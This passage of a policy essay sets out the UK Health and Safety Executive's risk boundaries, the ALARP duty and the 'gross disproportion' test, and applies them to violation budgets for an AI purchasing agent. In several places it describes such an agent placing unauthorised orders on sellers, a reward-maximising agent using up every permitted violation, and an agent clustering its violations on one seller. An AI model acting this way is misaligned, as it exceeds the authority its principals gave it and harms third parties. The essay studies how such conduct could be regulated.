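- A broadly acceptable risk is so low that the regulator does not normally press for more, although the operator must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

For the risk of death, HSE put figures on the boundaries.

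| Boundary | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Between unacceptable and tolerable | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Between tolerable and broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

These figures are for individual risk, the yearly chance that a given exposed person dies. HSE insisted that assessors choose the right group of people before calculating it. For example, a national average risk of death from hang-gliding would be meaningless because hardly anyone hang-glides. For a nuclear plant, assessors imagine a person placed where the danger is greatest, so that the millions living far away do not lower the result.

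HSE also explained why there should be a ceiling. If a regulator only compares costs with benefits, a large enough benefit can justify any risk to a few people. HSE therefore combined that comparison with what it called an equity-based criterion, under which everyone has an unconditional right to some level of protection. Suppose, in the purchasing agent example, that the looser policy B earned £20 a task instead of £14. After subtracting the £70 that each violation costs the company and the seller together, B would be worth £13 a task and the careful policy A £8.60. Comparing only costs and benefits would favour B, although sellers would suffer five times as many unauthorised orders as under A and get none of the extra money. A ceiling of 0.05 violations per task would still rule B out.

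The framework also deals with the objection that a company can use compliance with official limits as a defence. The duty to reduce risk continues below the limit, so meeting the limit is not a complete defence. HSE also wrote that for the more serious risks an employer must meet the basic standard even if doing so puts it out of business. HSE could be this blunt because it did not depend on the industry's approval. The commission above it included members who represented employers, but the law barred the commission from instructing HSE in any particular licensing case.

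### Why 1 in 1,000 for workers

HSE based its ceiling for workers on the risks that some workers already ran. It estimated that the highest risk any substantial group ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 a year, and gave offshore oil workers, coalface miners and roofers as examples of high-risk groups. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers, exceeded that level. HSE admitted that gaps in the statistics made these risks hard to estimate.

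The death rates that HSE published for 1999/2000 show that few workers in the most dangerous industries could have faced a risk of 1 in 1,000. The rates were 1 in 12,984 for agriculture, forestry and related work, 1 in 14,564 for mining and quarrying (including offshore oil and gas), and 1 in 21,438 for construction. These averages include office staff as well as roofers, so some workers may have faced a much higher risk than the average. But if every death in mining and quarrying that year had fallen within one group whose members each ran a risk of 1 in 1,000, that group could have made up only about 7% of the workforce. In construction the figure is about 5%.

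The comparison was stronger in 1992, when HSE put the average risk in industries such as metal manufacturing and mineral extraction at roughly 1 in 4,000. At that average, up to a quarter of the workforce could have been at the limit. Work then became safer, but HSE kept the same limit. By 2001 it had conceded that "these limits rarely bite" and that most British industries did much better. It explained that the limits were based on the activities hardest to control and reflected international agreements.

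The radiation figures fit that explanation. HSE estimated that each millisievert (mSv) of radiation adds a 5 in 100,000 chance of fatal cancer. New guidance was about to limit workers to 20 mSv a year, a dose that adds a risk of exactly 1 in 1,000 by that estimate. The ceiling was therefore about as strict as the radiation rules the nuclear industry already had to meet.

A death rate also doesn't establish that workers have "accepted" a risk. HSE pointed out that workers know about the risks they run, have some choice in the matter and get paid. But the rate shows only that people do the job, not that they would have turned down a safer one at the same wage, or that a safer one was available to them.

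### Why a tenth of that for the public

HSE said it "seems clear" that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower than the limit for workers, because people who live near a plant cannot choose whether to be exposed and some of them are especially susceptible to harm. These are good reasons for a lower limit, but they do not explain why HSE chose a factor of ten rather than five or fifty.

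HSE added that 1 in 10,000 happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. That is about right, since more than 5,000 road deaths a year among some 57 million people is roughly 1 in 11,000. However, people who use the roads benefit from doing so, and they can reduce their risk by driving more carefully or staying at home. HSE observed that people want risks imposed by others to be very low compared with those they choose. Someone who lived beside a plant that only just met the ceiling would bear an equally large risk from the plant in addition to the risk from traffic.

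Barnes wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000, ten times stricter than HSE's 1 in 10,000. HSE kept its own limit for large plants in every industry but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations. It chose the benchmark because a new station could achieve it and a regulator could measure it, whereas the earlier argument had been about what risk people would tolerate.

HSE turned down another of Barnes's proposals, an average limit of 1 in 5,000 for the workers at a plant. That average would have depended on whether the operator counted temporary staff, contractors and people who never went near the radiation. The same problem affects a violation budget. If the purchasing agent commits 50 violations in 1,000 buying tasks, its rate is 0.05. If the company also counts 1,000 price checks in which the agent buys nothing, the rate falls to 0.025, even though the sellers are no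 better off.

HSE also justified tolerating a risk by the benefits it brings, such as jobs, cheaper goods or a reliable supply of electricity. This justification works best when the same people bear the risk and receive the benefit. Electricity kills about one person in a million each year, but it lights homes and runs life-support machines. The justification is weaker for a dam, which endangers the people nearby while its benefits spread much further. HSE noted that the French utility EDF compensated communities beside its nuclear stations with cheaper power and subsidised amenities.

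Sellers who receive an unauthorised order are more like a plant's neighbours than its workers, since they neither chose the agent nor gain from its shortcuts. If a regulator allowed 0.05 violations per task when only the company that deployed the agent bears the loss, HSE's factor of ten would lower the limit to 0.005 when the loss falls on sellers. Policy A (0.02) and policy B (0.10) would both exceed that limit.

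### Why 1 in a million at the bottom

The lower boundary has better support. HSE compared a risk of 1 in a million a year with that of being electrocuted at home, and noted that it is about a hundred times smaller than the risk from traffic. In 2001 it added that the background risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 a year. An extra 1 in a million raises that by one part in ten thousand, so it is reasonable to conclude that an individual would not change their behaviour because of it.

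A regulator may still have reason to act on a risk of this size. In the late 1990s the public's risk of death from gas in the home was 1 in 1,510,000 a year, which is below the boundary. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and exposed their tenants, often young people, to a much higher risk than average. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, ministers asked for proposals to license adventure centres. The historic risk was low, but licensing had support in the public consultation and became law.

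Partly for this reason, HSE describes its figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense. It set them only for deaths, and for most other harms it relies on established good practice.

### Other ways to arrive at a number

In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed a nuclear plant to add a small fraction to the risks that people already face. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of prompt death from other accidents. For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. With a risk of death from other accidents of about 5 in 10,000 a year, the first goal comes to about 1 in 2 million a year.

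The American figure is 200 times stricter than Britain's ceiling for the public, but it is a goal for the average neighbour, while the British figure is a limit for the person most at risk. Setting the goal as a fraction of the accidental death rate is attractive because a plant that meets it adds almost nothing to the dangers of ordinary life. But that rate can change for reasons unrelated to nuclear power. In the US it rose from about 40 per 100,000 people in 1986 to nearly 70 in 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. Recalculating the goal from the newer rate would have let nuclear plants become over 50% more dangerous.

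Other regulators compare a new system with the one it replaces. French railway engineers use the principle *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good", so a new signalling system may do worse on one hazard if it does enough better on others to compensate. European railway rules also let a company justify a risk by comparing it with a similar system already in use. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving cars. These must aim to make the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall.

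Comparing a new system with the one it would replace avoids the question of how much risk is tolerable in the abstract. It also has a practical advantage, since refusing a safer system would lead to more deaths. But the comparison carries over the faults of its baseline. The British Act partly addresses this by using a careful and competent driver as the standard, because the average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. However, national statistics don't directly show the accident rate of careful and competent drivers.

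The purchasing agent's violation budget depends heavily on the baseline the regulator chooses. Suppose the company's human buyers used to place an unauthorised order in 2% of tasks. If the agent must do no worse than they did, its budget is 0.02, which policy A just meets. If the baseline were instead careful and competent buyers, who placed such orders in only 0.5% of tasks, the budget would be 0.005 and policy A would fail. Suppose also that sellers already receive 1,000 mistaken orders a year from other sources. A rule modelled on the US goals would let the agent add one more a year, so at policy A's rate it could complete only 50 tasks a year. Choosing among these rules would still take judgement, but a regulator would have to give its reasons in public and apply the same rule to every company.

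### How an objective became a target

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, turned the two boundaries into working figures for its inspectors, calling the upper one the basic safety level and the lower one the basic safety objective. For members of the public, the objective for radiation from a plant's normal operation was 0.02 mSv a year. This is HSE's lower boundary, a risk of 1 in a million, divided by a risk of 5 in 100,000 per millisievert.

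*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report to the prime minister on why British nuclear projects cost so much, uses this figure as an example of over-regulation. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. In Cornwall, where the ground gives off more radon, the average is 8.3 mSv. One transatlantic flight delivers about 0.08 mSv, four times the yearly objective. The legal limit for the public is 1 mSv, and British health authorities recommend planning for no more than 0.3 mSv from any single new source.

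In principle, inspectors used the objective only to decide when to stop asking for more. According to Fingleton, both companies and regulators came to treat it as something to achieve, partly because of its name and because ONR described the objectives as reflecting "modern standards and expectations". The objectives also became stricter. In 2006 the regulator lowered its dose figures because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had hardly changed. An industry that did better than required could therefore expect a stricter standard later.

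Fingleton found that companies often added safeguards because they expected arguing with the regulator to take more effort. The designers of one proposed reactor, for example, added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that limit is the public one of 1 mSv a year, the filters would reduce the most exposed person's dose by 0.0001 mSv a year, which by HSE's estimate would lower their yearly risk of death by 1 in 200 million.

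The evidence that people treated the objective as a target is fairly persuasive, although Fingleton does not cite the evidence behind the case studies, partly so that contributors could speak freely. The argument that 0.02 mSv is too low is weaker. By the same risk estimate, 2.7 mSv a year carries a risk of about 1 in 7,400, which is above HSE's ceiling for the public. People therefore face more risk from nature and medicine than a regulator would let a factory impose on them, but this is little help in deciding how much the factory should be allowed to add.

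The objective is calculated by dividing one figure by another, so anyone who rejects it must also reject one of those figures. They could argue that very small doses do less harm than the standard estimate implies, which scientists disagree about, or that 1 in a million is too strict a boundary. Raising the objective to 0.3 mSv without changing the estimate would mean calling a risk of 1 in 67,000 broadly acceptable, which is fifteen times HSE's figure.

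### The regulator's reply

Fingleton recommended that the government define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector and that regulators then review all their numerical targets. In March 2026 ministers told the UK Parliament that an independent panel would examine how the industry and its regulators interpret the framework. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that clarification of the risk definitions was more than 90 days late.

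ONR had meanwhile published its own proposal, a consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). The final version is due in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future UK nuclear* (2026). The draft keeps HSE's boundaries and the name "basic safety level" but renames the lower boundary the "regulatory focus level". When the estimated risk is below that level, inspectors check that the estimate is credible and do not seek further improvements. ONR writes that these levels "should not be viewed as targets or objectives", that the framework has no legal status, and that companies may use their own measures of risk.

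This answers part of the criticism. An inspector who asked for better filters on a plant already below the focus level would now go against ONR's written policy. Under the draft, risk estimates should also be realistic, because HSE based the boundaries on real industrial data. A company that compared a deliberately pessimistic estimate with those boundaries would end up with more protection than HSE intended.

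But under the new name, a company that wants to avoid a long argument with ONR will still design its plant to fall below the level at which inspectors lose interest. ONR could change that only by showing, case by case, that it readily approves well-argued designs above the focus level.

Nuclear companies treated a lower boundary as a target and spent too much on safety, whereas a reward-maximising AI agent tends to use up all the violations it is allowed. A regulator that applied Britain's ceiling to AI agents would therefore also need to adopt Britain's duty to keep reducing risk below that ceiling.

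### Numerical limits for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, make the fullest case for using numerical limits in AI. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a threshold might require that a model not raise the chance of a certain kind of attack by more than a stated amount. Regulators of aviation, shipping and spaceflight already use such thresholds.

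The main argument for risk thresholds is that they apply directly to the harm other people suffer, whereas a capability that triggers extra safeguards may turn out to be harmless. Risk thresholds also make different dangers comparable. If a company sets one capability threshold for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons, it may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. If it expressed both risks as expected deaths, it could see the difference and move its safety budget accordingly.

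A threshold chosen in advance also makes it harder for a company to declare whatever results it gets acceptable. With a published threshold, outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" stayed within it.

Koessler and colleagues also argue that risk thresholds remain useful as technology changes, because they leave companies free to choose their safeguards. This is a good reply to the complaint that regulators cannot keep up with AI. ONR's 2026 draft uses the same boundaries for individual risk that HSE published in 1992, although reactor designs and methods of analysis have changed greatly since then. A regulator that limited the harm to sellers would not need to know how the next purchasing agent works, and the developer could use its better knowledge to find the cheapest way to comply.

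There are serious objections to numerical limits. Estimates of the risk from advanced AI are highly unreliable, and a general-purpose model can cause harm in more ways than anyone can list. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Someone still has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count and what to do about uncertainty.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. They mainly recommend using the thresholds indirectly. A company or regulator first sets the acceptable risk of a given harm, then traces how a model could cause it and works out the level of ability at which the risk would become too high without extra safeguards. That level helps to set the capability threshold, which the company uses in its daily decisions. US nuclear regulators similarly use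 their safety goals to judge whether plants in general need a new safeguard. Risk thresholds can also inform decisions directly, as one consideration among several. Exceeding a threshold might oblige a company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests, instead of automatically stopping a release.

This caution weakens Koessler and colleagues' argument that a threshold stops a company from rationalising its results. If the threshold only informs the decision, a company that wants to release a model can acknowledge the number, point to other considerations and proceed. Having to notify a regulator would make that harder, particularly if the regulator could block the release. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as ultimately "the most legitimate actors" to define the thresholds, and they would give the numbers more weight as estimates improve.

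The case for a binding number is stronger for routine violations, because they happen often enough to count. A regulator might not need to know how much harm each one does to set a limit. British regulators often could not work out the chance of illness from a given exposure to a toxic substance. But for the most worrying substances, the Health and Safety Executive set a maximum exposure based on what was reasonably practicable in the kind of work where control was hardest. Employers had to stay below it and reduce exposure further where they could. A regulator could similarly cap unauthorised purchases at the rate that a well-run agent achieves in the most difficult legitimate use.

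ONR's draft also shows how a budget could depend on severity. For accidents that expose someone outside the site, the basic safety level allows a dose of 0.1 to 1 mSv once a year but a dose above 1,000 mSv only once in 10,000 years. The permitted frequency falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in dose. For the purchasing agent, a single overall average would count an unwanted box of pens the same as an unwanted photocopier. A scale like ONR's might instead allow 0.05 unauthorised orders per task below £10, 0.005 between £10 and £100, and 0.0005 between £100 and £1,000.

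Under the draft, a plant's operator also may not justify a period of unusually high risk solely by averaging the risk over a longer time, and must show that suitable controls are in place during that period. An expected violation budget has no such rule, so the purchasing agent could place all 50 of its permitted orders in one afternoon, perhaps all with the same small seller.

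## The case for cutting risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate

Even when a risk is below the regulator's ceiling, British law requires whoever runs a hazardous activity to keep adding precautions until the next one would cost far more than the risk it removes is worth. Under the same rule, an AI agent's violation budget would be based on the cost of avoiding a violation and the harm a violation does.

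### Edwards v National Coal Board

The leading case dates from 1949. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in South Wales, was walking along an underground roadway when a large amount of rock fell from its side and killed him. The fall came from a "glassy slant", a hard, slippery surface that does not bind to the rock beside it. This one was a fossilised tree. The wall had seemed strong, and the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines, had not supported it with timber or lining.

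The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed could defend against a claim for damages only by proving that preventing the failure had not been reasonably practicable. The Board argued that nobody could have seen the flaw, and that guarding against such flaws would have meant supporting every roadway in every mine, which would have been too expensive.

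The Court of Appeal rejected this argument. The Board could have worked out which roadways needed support instead of choosing between supporting all of them and none, but it had never made that comparison. Lord Justice Asquith said an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and must do so before an accident happens. The defence succeeds only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

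The test therefore favours safety in two ways. The owner has to prove its case, and showing that a precaution would have cost somewhat more than it was worth is not enough. This is partly because Parliament, in the 1911 Act, had made security the rule and impracticability the exception, and a generous reading of the exception would have left little of the rule. But the court did not say how large a disproportion must be to count as gross.

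By the same reasoning, the company with the purchasing agent could not defend an unauthorised order by saying that a manager cannot check every purchase. Before it put the agent to work, it would need to have considered which purchases most needed checking, such as large orders or goods that the seller cannot take back.

### The duty since 1974

The *Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974* applies the same phrase to nearly all work in Britain. Section 2 makes employers protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 3 requires similar protection for other people the business puts at risk, such as a plant's neighbours. Regulators usually call this standard ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". An employer can commit an offence even if nobody is harmed.

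Under section 40, an employer accused of breaking these duties must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In Davies v Health and Safety Executive (2002), the Court of Appeal upheld this reversal of the usual burden of proof, partly because the employer is the one who knows the relevant facts.

The same is true of AI developers, who can measure how an agent behaves at different settings. A developer who bore the burden of proof could still choose the budget, but would have to produce those measurements if challenged. If it had never tested a tighter setting, it would struggle to prove that one was impracticable.

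Most decisions under the 1974 Act involve no calculation. HSE's guidance for its inspectors starts from established good practice, which employers should follow where it fits the circumstances. Cost-benefit analysis, which expresses the costs and benefits of a precaution in money, is for cases where good practice does not exist, is out of date or does not cover the particular combination of hazards. Even then, a simple comparison is often enough. An employer cannot rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone or use one to undermine existing standards, for example to justify leaving out a machine guard that the rest of its industry fits.

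ONR's policy *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*, published in September 2026, lists official codes, regulators' guidance, and practice in other industries and countries as sources of good practice. It describes good practice as a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. Asking the user to confirm before paying may be good practice for shopping agents. If it is, a regulator could conclude that the agent in the swimsuit case should have asked, without putting a value on the harm. It is much less clear how reliably an agent should recognise that an old permission does not cover a new purchase, and comparing costs and benefits would be useful there.

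### How far the scales tilt

Engineers express this tilt toward safety as a disproportion factor, F. If F is 3, an employer may refuse a precaution only when it costs more than three times its benefit. If F is 1, this becomes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

HSE gives rules of thumb for F but no formula. The courts have not settled which factors determine whether a cost is grossly disproportionate, and HSE states that it "has not formulated an algorithm" to decide the matter. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE had submitted to the Sizewell B inquiry:

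- For risks to workers, the factor is up to 3.
- For low risks to members of the public, it is 2.
- For high risks to members of the public, it is 10.

Inspectors of other major hazards used similar figures. The higher the risk, the more an employer has to spend for the same benefit before it may stop cutting the risk.

When lives are at stake, the benefit depends on the value of preventing a fatality. British government departments put this at roughly £2 million in the early 2020s. The figure measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If a million people would each pay £2 to lower their own risk of death by one in a million, together they would pay £2 million and could expect one fewer death among them.

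Suppose a chemical works has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill the five workers on shift. Twenty workers share the shifts equally, so each has a yearly risk of death of 1 in 8,000, which is in HSE's tolerable region. An automatic valve that costs £200,000 and lasts 25 years would prevent four out of five explosions.

The valve would prevent 1/2,000 × 5 × 0.8 = 0.002 deaths a year on average. At £2 million per death prevented, that is worth £4,000 a year. The Treasury normally discounts future benefits by 3.5% a year, but HSE discounts safety benefits by only 1.5% because it assumes that the value of preventing a fatality rises by about 2% a year as people become richer. At that rate, 25 years of protection is worth about £83,000 today.

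The valve therefore costs 2.4 times its safety benefit. If the company only had to weigh cost against benefit, it could refuse to fit the valve, but with F at 3 it would have to fit it, because it could refuse only if the valve cost more than about £249,000.

HSE also deducts any savings from the cost. If the explosion would also destroy £10 million of equipment, the valve saves the company an average of £4,000 a year, worth about £66,000 over its life when discounted at 3.5%. The net cost falls to £134,000, or 1.6 times the safety benefit, and the company would have to fit the valve even with F at 2.

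The result depends heavily on the estimated chance of an explosion. If the chance were 1 in 4,000, the safety benefit would be about £41,000 and the net cost £167,000. The net cost would then be about four times the benefit, and the company could refuse. HSE expects employers to vary their assumptions in this way, particularly when they use the analysis to argue against a precaution.

### From deaths prevented to violations avoided

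For an AI agent, tightening the budget is a precaution. It costs the company some reward and prevents some harm. Write h for the harm that one violation does, in pounds, and λ for the shadow price, the reward lost for each violation avoided. Lowering the budget by a small amount Δ costs λΔ and prevents harm worth hΔ. The company may refuse only if λΔ is more than F × hΔ. Dividing both sides by Δ gives the rule:

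keep tightening while λ < F × h.

In the purchasing example, moving from policy B to the more careful policy A costs £50 for each violation avoided. Suppose each unauthorised order costs a seller £20 and costs the company nothing. If F is 3, the company must move to policy A, because £50 is below the limit of £60 per violation avoided. If F is 2, the limit is £40 and the company may stay with policy B.

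The developer can build this rule into training by penalising the agent a fixed F × h for each violation. At a penalty of £60, policy A scores 10 − 60 × 0.02 = £8.80 a task and policy B scores 14 − 60 × 0.10 = £8.00, so the agent learns policy A. At £40, A scores £9.20 and B scores £10.00, so it learns B. The developer sets the penalty first and the budget is whatever rate of violations results, which reverses the usual method.

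With only two policies, the choice is between making the whole reduction in violations and making none of it. In practice, each further reduction usually costs more than the last. Suppose there is also a policy C, under which the agent asks for permission twice, earns £8.50 a task and commits 0.01 violations. The table shows the rule applied with h at £20.

| Change of policy | Reward lost per task | Violations avoided per task | Cost per violation avoided | F = 2 (limit £40) | F = 3 (limit £60) | F = 10 (limit £200) |
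|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From B to A | £4.00 | 0.08 | £50 | May refuse | Must change | Must change |
| From A to C | £1.50 | 0.01 | £150 | May refuse | May refuse | Must change |
| Resulting budget | | | | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The factor could also fall as the agent becomes safer, in line with HSE's higher factor for higher risks. Suppose F falls in a straight line from 10 at 0.10 violations per task to 2 at 0.02. The company must then tighten the budget until F × £20 equals £50, which happens at 0.025 violations per task, where F is 2.5. It could meet that budget by using policy B for one task in sixteen and policy A for the rest.

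Under HSE's approach to savings, the losses a company avoids are subtracted from its cost of tightening. In the earlier example, each violation cost the company £30 and the seller £40, so the net cost of avoiding a violation falls from £50 to £20. This is less than the seller's £40, so the company would have to use policy A whatever the factor.

### New safeguards and the meaning of cost

The shadow price covers only the policies that the agent can already choose, but the British duty also requires the employer to look for new safeguards. Suppose the company could buy a payment lock, separate software that holds each payment until it finds a matching approval. With the lock, an agent following policy B commits 0.01 violations a task instead of 0.10, but fees and delays reduce its earnings from £14 to £13.

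The lock costs £1 for every 0.09 violations it avoids, or about £11 each. With h at £20, the company would have to install it even under an ordinary cost-benefit test. With the lock, the agent would earn more than under policy A or C and commit no more violations than under either. An algorithm choosing only among A, B and C could not select this option, however well the developer set the penalty. Showing that its shadow price exceeded F × h would therefore prove that the company had tuned its agent properly, but not that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

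The rule also needs a reward that someone can convert into money. The purchasing agent's reward is already in pounds, but other agents learn from scores, such as a customer's rating or another model's judgement of the answer. If tightening the budget loses 30 rating points per violation avoided, nobody can compare that loss with £60 until someone decides what a point is worth. The company would gain from setting the value high, because every safeguard would then look expensive.

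Even a reward measured in pounds can overstate the cost of following a rule. When an agent waits for permission to buy something and a discount expires, the company loses money if it needed the goods. But if the manager would have refused the purchase because nobody needed them, the company lost nothing, and a reward that counts the missed discount makes rule-breaking look more valuable than it is.

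HSE's factors also concern death and injury, whereas an unauthorised purchase mostly costs someone money. The usual reasons for giving risk reduction more weight than its cost apply better to some harms than to others.

### Whether the scales should tilt

Uncertainty is the most common reason for giving harm more weight than cost, but it doesn't justify the extra weight on its own. If estimates of harm are as likely to be too high as too low, and by similar amounts, the errors cancel out over many decisions, and weighing cost equally against harm gives the right answer on average. The case for multiplying harm by a factor is stronger when estimates tend to be too low. Suppose the known harm of a violation is £20, but half of all violations also cause £80 of unreported harm. The average harm is then £60, so a factor of 3 exactly corrects the estimate.

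The company making the estimate may also have a reason to skew it. If it overstates the cost of a precaution by half and reports only half the harm, a precaution whose cost equals its benefit will appear to cost three times its benefit. Regulators can correct for this bias by challenging the estimates or using a higher factor, but they should be careful about doing both. A company that makes pessimistic assumptions and then multiplies the result by 3 counts the same uncertainty twice.

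Another reason to require more than a simple balance of costs and harms is that the people at risk often have little bargaining power. Under a simple balance, a company is allowed to gain £50 by causing a seller £49 of harm, without paying the seller anything. If it needed the seller's consent, it would have to offer at least £49 and probably more. Workers can sometimes ask for higher wages in return for danger, but they may have few other jobs available and know less about the hazards than their employer. Neighbours of a plant usually can't negotiate at all. A disproportion factor above 1 makes the company act somewhat as if it needed these people's agreement.

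HSE's factors only partly reflect this argument. The factor for high risks to the public is more than three times the factor for workers, which fits the idea that imposed risks deserve extra weight. But the factor for low risks to the public is 2, less than the 3 that can apply to workers, even though neighbours have less choice. HSE evidently considers the level of risk as well as consent.

Critics of the tilt reply that the money has other uses. The valve in the chemical works would prevent 0.05 deaths over 25 years for £200,000, which is £4 million per death prevented, before discounting. Spending the same money on a safety measure that prevented deaths for £2 million each would save twice as many lives. This objection is strongest for public spending and for nuclear power, where electricity customers pay for precautions and delays may prolong the use of fossil fuels. It is weaker when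 the company would otherwise have paid the £200,000 to its shareholders.

Precautions can also create risks. At Hinkley Point C, the nuclear station under construction in Somerset, builders grind large areas of concrete to a very smooth finish, including underground areas where smoothness is not critical. In Liversedge's *A new path for nuclear*, Kelvin Williams, an occupational hygiene consultant at the site, describes how this work exposes people to silica dust, noise and vibration. A purchasing agent could cause a similar problem by asking for permission so often that managers approve everything without reading it. But a proper comparison would subtract such harms from the precaution's benefit before applying any factor. People failed to weigh the risks of grinding the concrete, and changing F would not correct that.

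The tilt is therefore most convincing for death and serious injury, which money cannot undo, especially when the people harmed did not agree to the risk. For an unwanted box of printer paper, full compensation would protect the seller better than a factor of 2. A seller who loses £20 and receives £20 is no worse off, whereas a factor of 2 would let the company use policy B and leave the seller with the loss. However, many sellers will not pursue small claims, and a higher factor is a reasonable substitute when compensation is rarely paid.

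### The challenge to "grossly"

In 2011 Lord Mance, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording" (quoted in Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*). In his view, an employer only had to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable. The case, Baker v Quantum Clothing Group, concerned knitting workers who had lost some of their hearing after years in noisy factories. The court found for the employers by three to two, largely because the majority judged whether a workplace was "safe" by the standards of the time.

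The wording supports this reading, because neither the older factory law in the case nor the 1974 Act mentions gross disproportion. But Parliament chose "reasonably practicable" in 1974, when the Edwards interpretation was already 25 years old, and could have used different words if it had wanted a different test. Lord Mance's remark did not change how regulators worked, and HSE still listed gross disproportion as the test when it updated its guidance in April 2023.

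The Nuclear Regulatory Review took up the objection in November 2025. In Recommendation 8, Fingleton proposed regulations that would replace the gross disproportion test with a test of what is proportionate after a "multi-faceted consideration of the level of risk". Nail, whose law firm Burges Salmon made a submission to the review, says the new test is substantively the same as the one the firm proposed. The change could reach well beyond nuclear power, because the 1974 Act covers most workplaces.

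If "proportionate" meant that costs should not exceed benefits, F would fall to 1. The chemical works could then refuse the £200,000 valve if only its £83,000 safety benefit counted, and the purchasing company could keep policy B whenever a violation did less than £50 of harm. If the word instead meant that high risks still deserve extra weight, F might stay close to HSE's present figures. Recommendation 8 gives no number, so employers and inspectors could argue about "proportionate" much as they now argue about "grossly".

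It is also doubtful that the legal test caused the excesses Fingleton described. The air filters on the proposed reactor would have lowered the most exposed person's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 200 million. At £2 million per fatality prevented, that reduction is worth 1p a year, or 10p with HSE's highest factor. Even if a million people had received the same benefit, the total would have been £100,000 a year with that factor. If the filters cost more than that, the existing test allowed the designers to leave them out.

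ONR has acknowledged cases in which industry's or regulators' interpretation of the duty led to disproportionate results, and it emphasizes improving how people understand and apply the duty. But the duty's wording may be partly responsible. A company that has to prove the cost is grossly disproportionate, without knowing how much disproportion is enough, has good reason to buy the filters rather than argue. A published factor would reduce the fear of losing that argument without necessarily lowering the standard.

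### What the government has done since

The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) accepted all 47 recommendations in principle but left the future of Recommendation 8 unclear. In the main text, the government promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which suggests that the phrase will stay. In the annex, it promises to clarify the legal definition of proportionality, taking into account the changes suggested in Recommendation 8, which could mean replacing the phrase. Minhinick, in a law firm's commentary also titled *Building our nuclear nation*, notes that ministers will not carry out every recommendation exactly as proposed.

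The government planned to consult industry and trade unions by summer 2026 and to finish any changes by the end of the year. It also promised to maintain protections for workers and the public. That promise would be hard to keep if F fell to 1, because some precautions that employers must now take would become optional. A definition that put HSE's existing factors into law would fit that promise better.

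The government separately asked its expert panel on tolerable risk to consider a lower limit to the duty, so that a risk at or below the broadly acceptable level would count as ALARP unless there were compelling reasons to do more. Under a similar rule for agents, a company would not have to keep testing additional safeguards once violations were very rare, but a regulator would first have to decide how rare was enough.

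Progress has been slow. The King's Speech in May announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill, and 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* lists Recommendation 8 among the reforms the bill might include. In June, the energy minister Michael Shanks told Parliament that work on the bill was under way and that the government expected to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027, according to *Nuclear Power* (2026). Wangmo reports that by late September the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. ONR has revised its guidance on safety cases to encourage clearer and more proportionate arguments, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

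Some critics doubt that the reforms have a sound basis. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue that the government relies on assumption instead of evidence, plays down safety risks and denies trade-offs. Campaign groups had complained in *Further comments from non-government organisation members of the ONR-NGO Forum* (2025) that the review's interim report claimed to have evidence but presented none. The most useful evidence on gross disproportion would be a set of real decisions showing the cost of each precaution, the risk it removed and the factor the company applied. Readers could then see whether the legal test had demanded too much or companies had gone beyond it.

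The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed the more drastic step of abolishing the 50-year-old duty to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", which closely resembles the British rule, and relying on dose limits instead. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, quotes the health physicist Emily Caffrey, who considers the old duty a fair idea that in practice forced companies into ever stricter measures. Frazin (2026), in *US moves to eliminate longtime radiation safety principle for nuclear power*, reports that supporters of the change also regard fixed limits as less subjective, but includes a warning that doses could rise "all the way up to regulatory limits" without any penalty. Plant managers may still keep doses down out of professional habit or fear of bad publicity, reasons that a reward-maximising agent lacks.

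## The case for a political decision, by government or by the people exposed

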